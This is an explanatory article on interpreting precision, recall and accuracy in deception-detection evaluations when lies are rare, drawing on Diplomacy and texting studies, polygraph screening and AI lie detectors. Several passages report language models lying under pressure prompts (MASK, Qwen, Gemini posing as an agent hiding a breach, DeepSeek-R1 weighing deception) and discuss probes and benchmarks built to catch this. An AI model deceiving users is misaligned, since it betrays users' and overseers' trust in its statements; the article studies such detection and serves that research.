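# Reading confusion matrices when lies are rare: precision, recall and agreement in deception-detection evaluations

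## What a confusion matrix counts, and how rare lies are

Deception detection means trying to tell whether a person or an AI system was lying, based on what they wrote or said or on other evidence, such as a language model's internal activity. The detector can be a human reader, a statistical model or any other program. To test it, researchers collect messages already labeled as lies or truthful, have the detector classify each one, and compare its classifications with the labels. A confusion matrix is a two-by-two table that counts the messages with each combination of label and classification.

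The usual summaries of a detector's quality (accuracy, recall and precision) are all ratios of numbers in that table. When lies are rare, these ratios can differ widely for the same detector. Lies usually are rare, making up between 5% and 10% of messages in the two studies below that had senders label their own messages.

### What an evaluation compares

An evaluation needs a set of messages, a reference label for each one (the label the researchers take as correct), and the detector's flags, which mark the messages it classifies as lies. A lie here is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to mislead. The reference label is usually the hardest part to obtain because it depends on what the speaker believed and intended.

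With people, the simplest way to get a reference label is to ask the liar. Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, did this with Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and break alliances. Senders had to mark each message as truthful or a lie before a chat program would deliver it, and recipients then marked which it seemed to be. The sender's mark is the reference label and the recipient's is the flag, so the recipient is the detector. Reynolds, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Butler Lies From Both Sides*, did the same with ordinary texting. In 82 pairs of students, each student entered the last 15 messages they had sent the other, rated their own for deceptiveness, and then rated their partner's. Coders later removed jokes, including messages like "lol" that senders don't expect readers to take literally.

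Researchers can't collect a private record of what a language model believes, so they have to infer it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement S that differs from the belief B, with the intent that the receiver accept S as true. To obtain S, the researchers give the model a prompt that rewards a false answer about some fact. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms to establish B. They count a contradiction between S and B as a lie, but not an evasive answer or a case where the model gave no consistent answer to the neutral questions. A second language model reduces each answer to a value that a program can compare. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

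MASK scores the honesty of models, but its labels can also be used to test deception detectors. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that the labels are suitable for this. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a MASK prompt that casts it as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini assured the President that all was well and added stage directions about its ramrod posture. MASK would label this dishonest, but the stage directions suggest that Gemini was writing fiction, much as an actor says false things without trying to fool the audience. In another trial, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it so hard to talk Gemini out of this that they think the prompt had changed its belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was not a lie either. If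 they are right, evaluators count some messages as lies that are not lies, and they cannot detect these errors from the confusion matrix alone.

The detectors differ as much as the labels do, but their outputs are all counted in the same kind of confusion matrix. *Caught in the Act* (2025) trains probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, and compares them with language models that judge the text alone. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) needs only ordinary access to the model. It asks the model how likely its own claim is to be true and treats a low answer as a sign of deception.

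### The four cells

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 messages, of which 50 are lies. The numbers are invented.

| Reference label | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Truthful | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

"Positive" means that the detector flagged a message as a lie, and "true" or "false" means that the detector was right or wrong. A false negative is a lie the detector missed, and a false positive is a truthful message it flagged. The two errors can have different causes. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), a Mistral language model judged texts written by people and gave reasons for its verdicts. When it missed a deceptive text, it often cited an honest tone or a coherent story. Its most common reason for flagging a truthful text was that the text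 misrepresented facts or science.

The share of messages that are lies, 50 of 1,000 or 5%, is the prevalence, also called the base rate. The other measures come from dividing one part of the table by another:

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (sensitivity, true positive rate) | flagged lies | all lies | 40 / 50 = 80% |
| False positive rate | flagged truthful messages | all truthful messages | 95 / 950 = 10% |
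| Specificity | unflagged truthful messages | all truthful messages | 855 / 950 = 90% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | flagged lies | all flagged messages | 40 / 135 = 30% |
| Accuracy | flagged lies plus unflagged truthful messages | all messages | 895 / 1,000 = 89.5% |

Specificity and the false positive rate always add up to one, so either gives the other. Recall is calculated only from the lies and the false positive rate only from the truthful messages, so adding more truthful messages of the same kind changes neither. It does change precision and accuracy, which are calculated from both groups. When lies are rare, a detector that never flags anything can also have higher accuracy than one that catches most lies. Here it gets all 950 truthful messages right and scores 95%, while the detector that catches four lies in five scores 89.5%.

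In the table above, the rows hold the reference label and the columns hold the flags, with lies first. Other papers swap the rows and columns or put truthful messages first. Peskov and colleagues keep the sender's label in the rows but put truth first, so their top left cell, "Straightforward", holds true negatives instead of true positives. They call a lie the recipient suspected "Caught", a lie the recipient believed "Deceived", and a true message the recipient disbelieved "Cassandra". Anyone who copies numbers from a published matrix by position risks computing precision and calling it recall, so it is worth reading the row and column labels first.

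### The share of lies flagged and the share of flags that are lies

Recall and precision have the same numerator, the number of lies flagged, which is 40 in the invented table. Recall is that number divided by all the lies, or 80%, and precision is that number divided by all the flags, or 30%. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary English. "The detector catches 80% of lies" describes recall, but a reader may wrongly conclude that a flagged message has an 80% chance of being a lie, when the chance is 30%.

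The texting study supplies real numbers. Reynolds and colleagues report that receivers judged 2,024 of 2,341 messages correctly, an accuracy of 86.5%. Senders had told 219 lies and receivers had flagged 192 messages. These totals are enough to recover the four cells. There were 2,341 − 2,024 = 317 errors, and every error is either a lie without a flag or a flag without a lie. Each flagged lie appears once among the 219 and once among the 192, so, writing TP for the number of flagged lies,

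219 + 192 − 2 × TP = 317, which gives TP = 47.

The receivers therefore caught 47 of 219 lies, a recall of 21%, and were right 47 of the 192 times they suspected a lie, a precision of 24%. The paper's counts disagree with each other by a message or two in places, so each cell may be off by about that much. Nearly all of the 86.5% accuracy comes from the 1,977 truthful messages that nobody suspected. If the receivers had trusted every message, their accuracy would have been 90.6%.

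Even specialists can describe one measure in words that suggest another. In the Diplomacy paper, Peskov and colleagues write that "Humans spot 88.3% of lies", which sounds like recall but almost certainly isn't. Recipients flagged about as many messages as senders marked as lies. When those two totals are equal, recall, precision and their harmonic mean, F1, are all equal. The paper gives human players an F1 of 22.5 out of 100 on lies, so the 88.3% is most likely accuracy, and the recall somewhere near a fifth. Peskov and colleagues do warn in the next sentence that the figure "sounds better than it is".

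### How rare lies are

In the nine of twelve Diplomacy games that Peskov and colleagues used to train their models, senders marked 591 of 13,132 messages as lies, or 4.5%. Across all twelve games, which contain 17,289 messages, the share is close to 5%. This low rate is a little surprising, since betrayal is central to Diplomacy and the researchers paid a $10 bonus for the most successful lies, but good liars seem to need many true messages to make their false ones believable.

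Lies made up 9.4% of the students' text messages. They were more common in messages about starting, ending or arranging contact (103 of 474, or 21.7%) than in the rest (116 of 1,867, or 6.2%). Reynolds and colleagues add that people in three earlier studies reported lying in about a tenth of their messages. In a later study of people's 30 most recent texts, described in Scientific American's *This Is How Often People Lie in a Day*, 23% of participants found no deceptive texts, and the great majority of the rest put the share at 10% or less.

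More research has been done on how many lies people tell per day. In *Lying in Everyday Life*, DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996) had people keep diaries, in which 77 college students reported about two lies a day and 70 members of the local community reported about one. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours, counting any intentional attempt to mislead, including truths with essential details left out. The mean was 1.65, but 59.9% of respondents reported none, and 5.3% accounted for half of all the lies. Serota and colleagues found the skew again in the raw data from older studies and in a new survey of students. Scientific American reports that a survey of 205 people by the communication researcher David Markowitz found a mean of 1.08 lies a day, again raised by a few frequent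 liars. In *A Few Prolific Liars*, Levine concludes that the average is misleading because most people lie less often than the average.

A figure of 1.65 lies a day does not give the prevalence of lies, because nobody counted the true statements. Diary studies tried to supply a denominator by having people log their conversations. According to Serota and colleagues, the resulting ratio is unreliable because participants logged only interactions of ten minutes or more but also recorded lies from shorter ones.

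All these figures also rely on self-reports. Serota and colleagues argue that under-reporting is unlikely to have distorted their survey much, because it found more lies per day than the diaries did, whereas diaries usually produce higher numbers than surveys on sensitive subjects like drinking. This offers some reassurance about the survey relative to the diaries, but does little to rule out that both are too low.

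For an evaluation, the skew in who lies matters at least as much as the average rate of lying. If a few people tell most of the lies, the prevalence in a set of messages depends heavily on who sent them. In one Diplomacy game, senders marked 8% of their messages as lies, well above the figure for the whole collection. There is therefore no general rate of lying that applies to every set of messages.

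### Test sets with many lies

Laboratory studies have mostly used a very different mix of lies and truths. Reynolds and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments that showed people equal numbers of each, in which average accuracy was 54%, barely better than chance. An even split provides plenty of lies to study and a simple baseline for accuracy, since flagging everything and flagging nothing both score 50%.

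It also gives results that do not describe ordinary messages. Accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity.

If recall and specificity stay constant, accuracy changes linearly with the share of lies. According to Reynolds and colleagues, Timothy Levine's experiments found this pattern. Accuracy was about 50% when half the messages were lies and 65% when none were. With no lies, accuracy equals specificity, so specificity was 65%. For accuracy to be 50% in the even mixture, recall must have been about 35%. Such judges are more accurate when lies are rarer because they tend to believe messages, and most of those messages are true.

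Precision rises when lies are more common, even if the detector itself doesn't change. With 500 lies and 500 truthful messages, and the same recall and false positive rate, the invented detector flags 400 lies and 50 truthful messages. Its precision is then 89%, compared with 30% when there were 50 lies in a thousand messages, while its accuracy drops from 89.5% to 85%.

Evaluations of language models also tend to contain many lies, because researchers have to provoke them. Under MASK's pressure prompts, models lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. *Caught in the Act* classed 66.5% of the responses from a small Qwen model as deceptive, and 79.2% of those from a larger one. These rates reflect the prompts at least as much as the models. They can't be applied to ordinary chatbot traffic, where no sender labels the messages and any estimate of the rate has to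 start from a fallible detector. *Confidently Deceptive* reports detection scores of up to 0.99 for lies induced by the experimenters, and up to 0.89 for lies that emerged without such instruction. An operator can't work out from these scores alone how many flags on live traffic would be correct, because the rate of lies there isn't reliably known.

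## Working out what precision is possible before testing

A detector's recall, its false positive rate and the prevalence of lies in the messages it will read together determine its precision. Anyone planning to use a detector can estimate its precision from plausible values of these three numbers before labelling any messages. This can save a lot of work, because when lies are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the detector's error rates are very low.

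### Counting 10,000 messages

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 messages are lies, and that a detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. Of the 100 lies, the detector flags 90. Of the 9,900 truthful messages, it flags 5%, or 495. That makes 585 flags, of which 90 are right, so the precision is about 15%.

More than five in six flags are wrong, even though the detector wrongly flags only one truthful message in twenty. There are 99 truthful messages for every lie, so the wrongly flagged messages far outnumber the flagged lies. If 500 of the messages were lies, about the proportion in the Diplomacy games, the same detector would flag 450 lies and 475 truthful messages, for a precision of 49%.

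### From counts to a formula

Let p stand for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Flagged lies then make up p × r of all messages, and flagged truthful messages make up (1 − p) × f. Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

This is a case of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The evidence here is the flag. Before it, the probability that a message is a lie is p, and after it, the probability is the precision. With recall at 90%, the formula gives these values:

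| False positive rate | 50% lies | 5% lies | 1% lies | 0.1% lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 49% | 15% | 2% |
| 1% | 99% | 83% | 48% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 47% |

In a laboratory test with equal numbers of lies and truths, the three detectors in this table have similar precision. At a lie prevalence of 0.1%, one has a precision of about 50% and another about 2%.

The formula is easier to reason with when it uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prevalence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Dividing flagged lies by flagged truthful messages gives

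odds that a flag is right = p / (1 − p) × r / f.

The first factor is the odds of a lie before any flag. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false positive rate. In the example, the odds of a lie are 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 90 / 5 = 18, so the odds that a flag is right are 18 to 99, or 2 to 11. This again gives a precision of 2 / 13, or about 15%.

The odds form separates the effect of the detector's error rates from the effect of how common lies are among the messages, provided that the error rates stay the same when prevalence changes. It also shows why a low false positive rate matters so much. Raising recall from 90% to its maximum of 100% multiplies the odds by only 1.1 and lifts the precision in the example from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 1% multiplies the odds by five and lifts the precision from 15% to 48%.

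The calculation also works backwards from published results. Suppose the Diplomacy players' recall and precision were both 22.5%, the earlier reading of their F1 score, and the prevalence of lies was 5%. The odds that a suspicion was right were then 0.29, and the odds that any message was a lie were 0.053. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 5.5, and dividing recall by that ratio gives a false positive rate of about 4%. The players therefore believed about 96% of the true messages they received, but more than three quarters of their suspicions were wrong.

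### The false positive rate that a target requires

Someone who needs a certain precision, t, can solve the same equation for the false positive rate:

f = r × p / (1 − p) × (1 − t) / t.

If half the flags must be right, the last factor is 1. At 1% prevalence and 90% recall, the detector then needs a false positive rate of 0.9 × 1/99, or about 0.9%. If nine flags in ten must be right, the last factor is 1/9 and the rate has to be nine times lower. With recall at 90%, the highest false positive rates that meet three targets are:

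| Prevalence | Half of flags right | 80% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7% | 1.2% | 0.53% |
| 1% | 0.91% | 0.23% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.090% | 0.023% | 0.010% |

As a rough rule, for half of a high-recall detector's flags to be right, its false positive rate can't be much higher than the prevalence of lies. The limit is lower when recall is low. The Diplomacy players, whose recall was 22.5%, suspected 4% of true messages. For half of their suspicions to be right, they would have had to suspect only 1.2%.

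Assuming 100% recall gives a ceiling on precision. If a developer reports a false positive rate of 5% and the prevalence is 1%, precision can't exceed 17%, however many lies the detector catches. A buyer who needs 50% can rule out the detector without testing it, unless the developer can raise its threshold (the score above which it flags a message) and accept a lower recall.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

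US government agencies have long used the polygraph, which records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, to screen staff for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) assessed the evidence for this practice, especially its use at the Department of Energy's laboratories. One of its tables gives the expected results for 10,000 hypothetical employees, ten of whom are spies. Each case in the table is a person instead of a message, and a person who "fails" the test is counted as flagged.

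The Council assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that if one spy and one loyal employee took it, the spy would get the more suspicious score 90% of the time. The Council then worked out the results for two thresholds, a "suspicious" one that catches most spies and a "friendly" one that fails few people. The first four rows below are its counts, and the rest are calculated from them.

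| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Recall | 80% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 0.39% |
| Likelihood ratio | 5 | 51 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 99.5% |

The friendly threshold has ten times the likelihood ratio of the suspicious one, but 95% of the people who fail at that threshold are loyal. It also misses eight out of ten spies. Its accuracy is 99.5%, which is lower than the 99.9% an agency would score by passing everyone without testing them.

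Passing the friendly test is also weak evidence that someone is not a spy. Eight of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or 0.08%, compared with 0.10% of everyone tested. The National Research Council nevertheless found that many officials believed a pass "cleared" an employee, and it worried that agencies would relax other precautions as a result.

The Council compared settings using the false positive index, the number of false positives for each deceptive person correctly identified. The index here is about 200 at the suspicious threshold and 20 at the friendly one. The Council calculated it for many combinations of accuracy, threshold and base rate, and found that the base rate mattered by far the most. When it applied the same hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed were guilty. The odds form gives the same result, because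 with even odds of guilt, the odds that someone who fails is guilty equal the likelihood ratio, 5 to 1 or 51 to 1. With ten spies in 10,000, the same likelihood ratios multiply starting odds of 1 to 999.

The Council warned against taking its exact figures literally, since they rest on a simple statistical model of how test scores are distributed, and expected only the orders of magnitude to hold. It also thought 0.90 was too generous for real screening. The 57 studies it used to estimate accuracy were all about specific incidents, typically mock crimes in a laboratory, whereas screening involves broad questions about a whole career, so real screening would probably produce worse results than the table shows.

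A commission led by William Webster, a former director of the FBI, had proposed polygraph tests only for staff who could pose the greatest risk, and claimed that this "minimizes the risk of false positives". The Council replied that it would reduce the total number of false positives without making any single failed test more trustworthy. That is right if spies are no more common in the selected group than elsewhere. If they are more common, the starting odds are higher and so is precision, as the Council recognised when it discussed putting another screening test before the polygraph. Similarly, reading only a tenth of messages improves precision if they are the ones most likely to contain lies, but not if they are chosen at random.

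### Accuracy as a straight line

While rarer lies always lower the precision of a detector with fixed error rates, its accuracy can move in either direction. The communication researchers Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine proposed a model that predicts which. Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, describes it as the weighted average introduced earlier, with specificity called truth accuracy and recall called lie accuracy. Rearranged, it is the equation of a straight line:

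accuracy = truth accuracy + p × (lie accuracy − truth accuracy).

The line starts at the judge's accuracy on truths, when no messages are lies, and ends at the judge's accuracy on lies, when every message is a lie. Most people have a truth bias, meaning they judge more than half of all messages to be honest, so their overall accuracy falls as lies become more common.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, and found that people correctly classified 61% of truths and 47% of lies. With an even split of truths and lies, that gives the 54% average accuracy reported for such experiments. With 5% lies, predicted accuracy rises to 60%, but precision falls. These judges have a likelihood ratio of 47/39, or 1.2, so their precision is 55% with an even split and 6% when 5% of messages are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect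 in Deception Research* (2025), a reanalysis of the same data, describes even splits as "ubiquitous" in this research, so the familiar 54% largely reflects accuracy at that one proportion of lies.

The equation is only arithmetic, so it fits any set of judgments if both accuracies come from that set. Using it to predict results at another prevalence assumes that the two accuracies hold steady when the proportion of lies changes, which could be false. *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014) tested this assumption in three experiments, with samples of 120, 205 and 243, by varying the proportion of lies in an interactive task. In all three, accuracy rose in a straight line as honest messages became more common, with an average correlation of 0.61, whether the judges took part in the interaction or only watched.

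### An AI judge that suspects almost everyone

By contrast, a judge that is better at recognising lies than truths should become less accurate as lies become rarer. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) found such a judge in gemini-1.5-flash, a Google language model from 2024. Across 12 studies, the model decided whether people in recordings were lying. The studies used over 19,000 simulated participants, each giving a verdict and a reason, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an article from Markowitz's university. The researchers varied the length and type of recording, the background information, the share of lies and the persona assigned to the model. According to Cohen, in *Can AI detect when a person is lying*, the personas included an FBI analyst and a first-year college student, and they changed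 how suspicious the model was without making it meaningfully more accurate.

In short interrogations about cheating in a game, the model was right on 85.8% of lies and 19.5% of truths. Park and Levine's line predicts its overall accuracy as 19.5% plus 66.3 points times the prevalence of lies. With an even split of lies and truths, the predicted accuracy is 53%, about the same as the human average. With 5% lies, it is 23% for the model and 60% for people. A test with an even split would therefore not show how much worse than people the model would do on ordinary messages, where it would be wrong more than three times out of four.

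This judge has a recall of 85.8% but a false positive rate of 80.5%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.07. If 5% of messages are lies, a flag from this judge raises the chance that the message is a lie from 5% to 5.3%.

Markowitz and Levine also tested the effect of the base rate, using interviews that people had judged correctly more than 70% of the time. Cohen reports that the model's overall accuracy on these interviews was 42.7%. Accuracy fell to 15.9% with an "ecological" base rate, in which lies are as rare as in everyday life. A simpler explanation for the drop than Cohen's is that this condition contained more truthful people, and the model was bad at identifying truthful people. Cohen attributes the drop to dishonesty being harder to spot.

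The figure of 15.9% is also lower than the model's accuracy on either lies or truths in the short interrogations. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of those two, so a different share of lies couldn't have lowered it that far unless the model's error rates had also changed with the material. Since accuracy fell when truths became more common, the model was probably right on fewer than 16% of truths in these interviews, even worse than in the short interrogations.

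They changed much more when people talked about their friends. The model judged 71.7% of those statements truthful and was right 57.7% of the time. If half the statements were lies, it was right on about 79% of truths and 36% of lies, so its accuracy would rise as lies became rarer, as it does for humans. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) also found that OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1 did well on truths and poorly on lies. Knowing that a detector is a language model therefore isn't enough to predict whether its accuracy will rise or fall as lies become rarer. An evaluator needs to know its accuracy on truths and its accuracy on lies, both measured on similar material.

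### What a flag is worth when most flags are wrong

A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the first example in this section, only 15% of flags were right, but a reviewer who read all 585 flagged messages would see 90 of the 100 lies. The reviewer would have to read about 9,000 randomly chosen messages to see as many. A flag multiplies the odds that a message is a lie by 18, and precision is low only because lies are so rare.

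Doctors use tests this way. The National Research Council explains that they usually set a cheap first test to catch most people with a disease, even though most of those who test positive will be healthy. Everyone who tests positive then takes a more accurate test that is too expensive or invasive to give to everyone, such as a biopsy after a mammogram.

A second check can do the same for messages. Suppose another detector, with the same recall and false positive rate as the first, reads only the 585 flagged messages. It flags 81 of the 90 lies and about 25 of the 495 truthful messages, which raises precision from 15% to 77% but lowers recall from 90% to 81%. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. If both tend to flag the same awkward but honest messages, the second removes far fewer false positives.

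The value of a first filter also depends on what happens to those it flags. The Council found no second test for spies more accurate than the polygraph, so a failed test could only lead to a long investigation. It advised agencies to use failures as a reason to investigate and never as grounds for action against an employee. Acting on failures alone can do serious harm. The Webster commission reported that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, sometimes for years. A false flag on a chat message may take a reviewer only a minute to check, but the reviewer needs some evidence that the detector lacked, such as what the sender privately knew, to do more than guess again from the same text.

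The likelihood ratio is a better guide than precision to whether a flag carries any information. At the suspicious threshold, the hypothetical polygraph has a precision of only 0.5%, but it flags 1,606 of 10,000 employees, including eight of the ten spies. If 5% of messages were lies, the Gemini judge would have ten times that precision, but it would flag 81% of the messages to catch 86% of the lies. A reviewer would do nearly as well by reading the same number of messages at random.

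## Building the matrix: units, labels and denominators

The calculations so far started from given values of prevalence, recall and the false positive rate. To measure them, an evaluator first has to decide what counts as one item, what counts as a lie, who supplies each label, and what to do with items that nobody labelled. The evaluator can then fill in the four cells and divide one count by another. The Diplomacy study is a useful example because its published figures are enough to rebuild the matrix for its two test games. One sentence in the paper also shows how easily a rate can end up with the wrong denominator.

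### Messages or conversations

Suppose that 5% of messages are lies, that lies occur independently, and that a conversation counts as deceptive if it contains at least one lie. The chance that 20 messages are all truthful is 0.95^20, or 36%, so 64% of 20-message conversations are deceptive. False alarms accumulate in the same way. A detector with a 1% false positive rate per message has a 0.99^20, or 82%, chance of flagging nothing in a truthful 20-message conversation, so it raises a false alarm in 18% of them.

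Counting conversations can also make a poor detector look good. Take one that flags 20% of lies and 5% of truthful messages, and count a conversation as flagged if any message in it is flagged:

| | Messages | 20-message conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 5% | 64% |
| Recall | 20% | 72% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 64% |
| Precision | 17% | 67% |
| Likelihood ratio | 4 | 1.1 |

Recall and precision are both far higher for conversations than for messages, but a flag on a conversation adds almost no information, since 64% of conversations were deceptive anyway. In 61% of the deceptive conversations that the detector flags, every flag is on a truthful message. Real lies cluster because some people lie much more than others, so fewer conversations would contain a lie than this calculation predicts. Evaluators who want rates for conversations therefore have to count conversations directly,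 because they can't derive those rates from the rates for messages.

The word "conversation" also needs a definition. The Diplomacy data consist of 252 dialogues, each containing every message that one pair of players exchanged during a game, 69 on average. If lies occurred independently, about 97% of dialogues of that length would contain at least one. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on part of the same data, but its conversations cover one pair of players in a single turn and average nine messages.

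Other datasets use larger or smaller units. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023) combines 14 English deception datasets in one format. In one of them, taken from online games of Mafia, an item is everything a player wrote in a game, labeled according to the player's assigned role. These items average 4,691 tokens (words and punctuation marks), compared with 25 for a Diplomacy message. In the Mafia set, 23% of items are deceptive, but each item covers a player's whole game, so this figure can't be compared with the 5% of Diplomacy messages that are lies.

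*It Takes Two to Negotiate* (2023) sampled 16,000 sentences from Diplomacy messages, using only sentences that their senders had intended as truthful. This avoids a problem with splitting messages into sentences. Players were told to mark a message as a lie if it mixed truth with lies, so a sentence from a message marked as a lie may well be true.

Evaluators of language models may need to label a model's reasoning and its answer separately, because a single label can't distinguish a model that considers deceiving the user but answers honestly from one that considers it and then does it. DeceptionBench, a set of test scenarios, gives each scenario one label. For *DECOR* (2026), experts labelled 600 outputs from DeepSeek-R1 twice, once for the "Thought" and once for the "Response".

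Filtering changes the denominator even when the unit stays the same. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) used a version of the Diplomacy data limited to messages longer than five words, which left 11,366 messages from 10 games. If short replies like "sounds good" are rarely lies, removing them raises the prevalence of lies.

### What counted as a lie in Diplomacy

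Peskov and colleagues recruited a mix of top-ranked tournament players and committed beginners. The players made their moves on a Diplomacy website and negotiated through a bot on the chat platform Discord. The bot collected labels as players exchanged messages, so senders recorded their intentions and recipients their suspicions before they knew the outcome. Earlier research on Diplomacy had to identify betrayals afterwards.

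The researchers told players that a liar typically says something they know to be false to try to deceive the listener. Players had to choose either truth or lie. The researchers also regarded strategic omissions as deception, but the definition they gave players mentions only false statements. Two players who left out the same fact could therefore have labelled their messages differently.

Players earned at least $40 for finishing a game, and the winners shared another $24. The $10 bonus went to the player with the most messages that the sender marked as lies and the recipient believed. This gave players a reason to mark true messages as lies, so the researchers kept the bonus small and monitored the games as they happened. They found no player who marked more than about 20% of messages as lies. Nobody earned a bonus for labelling received messages correctly, though spotting a lie could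 help a player win.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) later changed both the definition of a lie and the labels players could choose. The study ran 24 games between people and Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play Diplomacy. Players could mark as lies any broken commitments, hedging about alliances and anything else they felt was deceptive, and they could also label a message "neutral". People marked only 318 of 7,395 messages as lies (4.3%), although a broader definition should produce more. They may have chosen "neutral" for some messages they would otherwise have marked as lies, and the games also differed from the earlier ones in having ten-minute turns and mostly AI opponents. Anyone building a matrix from these data has to choose whether to count neutral messages as truthful or drop them, and should report how many there were.

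Combining datasets can hide these differences. Borgese, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *The Deception Archive as a repository of standardized datasets*, converted 41 datasets with 387,995 statements to a single truthful-or-deceptive label. In one dataset, they relabelled stories from "imagined" to deceptive. A story made up at a researcher's request isn't necessarily meant to mislead anybody, so it would not be a lie under the definition the Diplomacy players used. The archive keeps the original labels, in this case "recalled" and "imagined", next to the new ones, so users can reverse the decision. It also grades how reliable each dataset's labels are, and the most common grade, given to 22 of the 41, is "clear but non-verifiable".

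### Codes and missing labels

In the released Diplomacy data, "true" means truthful and "false" means a lie, according to the dataset's description on Hugging Face (*Dataset Card for HateOffensive*, a title that seems to be left over from another dataset). Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) describe the codes the other way round in *PU-Lie*. They also report that about 4.5% of messages are lies, so they probably read the labels correctly and reversed them only in the description. Anyone who followed that description would conclude that about 95% of the messages were lies.

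Numerical codes are easier to mix up. On Hugging Face, the Diplomacy data codes a lie as 0 and a truthful message as 1, while the Deception Archive codes deceptive statements as 1 and truthful ones as 0. Velutharambath and Klinger's paper appears to contain a swap. Their text describes a set of 1,492 reviews of which 451 are truthful, but their table lists 451 as deceptive, so either 70% or 30% of the reviews are deceptive. Reading a few labelled items and comparing the prevalence with the original publication will catch most such errors.

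Recipients' labels in the Diplomacy data have a third value, "NOANNOTATION", for messages the recipient never labelled. Every message has a sender's label because the bot would not deliver a message without one. The data's release page, University of Maryland's *Diplomacy*, includes a sample dialogue of 11 messages between Russia and Turkey. Russia lied twice, first when proposing an alliance and again when agreeing to keep the Black Sea demilitarised, and Turkey believed both messages. Each player also believed the other's four truthful messages that both players had labelled. The last message, in which Russia apologises for an earlier attack, has no label from Turkey.

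If the evaluator drops that message, recall is 0/2, the false positive rate is 0/8, and the players' labels match on 8/10 messages. If the evaluator counts it as believed, recall is still 0/2, but the false positive rate is 0/9 and the labels match on 9/11. Precision is 0/0 either way, so it is undefined and should not be entered as 0%. A program that treats every label other than "true" as a suspicion would accidentally record a false alarm that Turkey never raised.

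Whether to drop unlabelled messages depends on the question. If an evaluator wants to know how well people judge the messages they consider, they should leave out unlabelled messages, which provide no evidence of this. If they want to know how many lies would go unflagged, they should count unlabelled messages with the believed ones, because nobody flagged them.

### Rebuilding the test matrix

Peskov and colleagues used nine games to train their models, one to tune them and two to test them. They report results for 2,475 messages from the two test games. They also divide the lies among these messages by whether the recipient and their best model identified them:

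| | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient correct | 10 | 32 |
| Recipient wrong | 28 | 137 |

The total is 207 lies. Recipients suspected 10 + 32 = 42 of them and believed 28 + 137 = 165.

The number of suspicions follows from the recipients' F1 score on lies, which the paper gives as 22.5%. F1 is twice the number of flagged lies divided by the sum of all lies and all flags, so

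2 × 42 / (207 + flags) = 0.225, which gives about 166 flags.

Of those 166 suspected messages, 42 were lies, so the other 124 were truthful. Recipients therefore believed 2,475 − 207 − 124 = 2,144 truthful messages.

| Sender's label | Suspected | Believed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 42 | 165 | 207 |
| Truthful | 124 | 2,144 | 2,268 |
| Total | 166 | 2,309 | 2,475 |

This matrix is reconstructed and does not appear in the paper. The published F1 is rounded, so the number of suspected messages could also be 167, with 125 truthful messages suspected and 2,143 believed.

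The paper's published macro F1, the average of the F1 scores on lies and on truthful messages, provides a check on the reconstruction. In the reconstruction, F1 on truthful messages is 2 × 2,144 / (2,268 + 2,309), or 93.7%. Averaging this with the 22.5% on lies gives 58.1%, which matches the published value. The paper's baseline for recipients' suspicions provides a separate check on the total of 166. Predicting that recipients would believe every message scored a macro F1 of 48.3%, which for 2,475 messages implies between 159 and 167 suspicions. Counting the released labels would settle whether the exact number is 166 or 167.

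The main rates are then:

| Measure | Fraction | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 42 / 207 | 20.3% |
| Precision | 42 / 166 | 25.3% |
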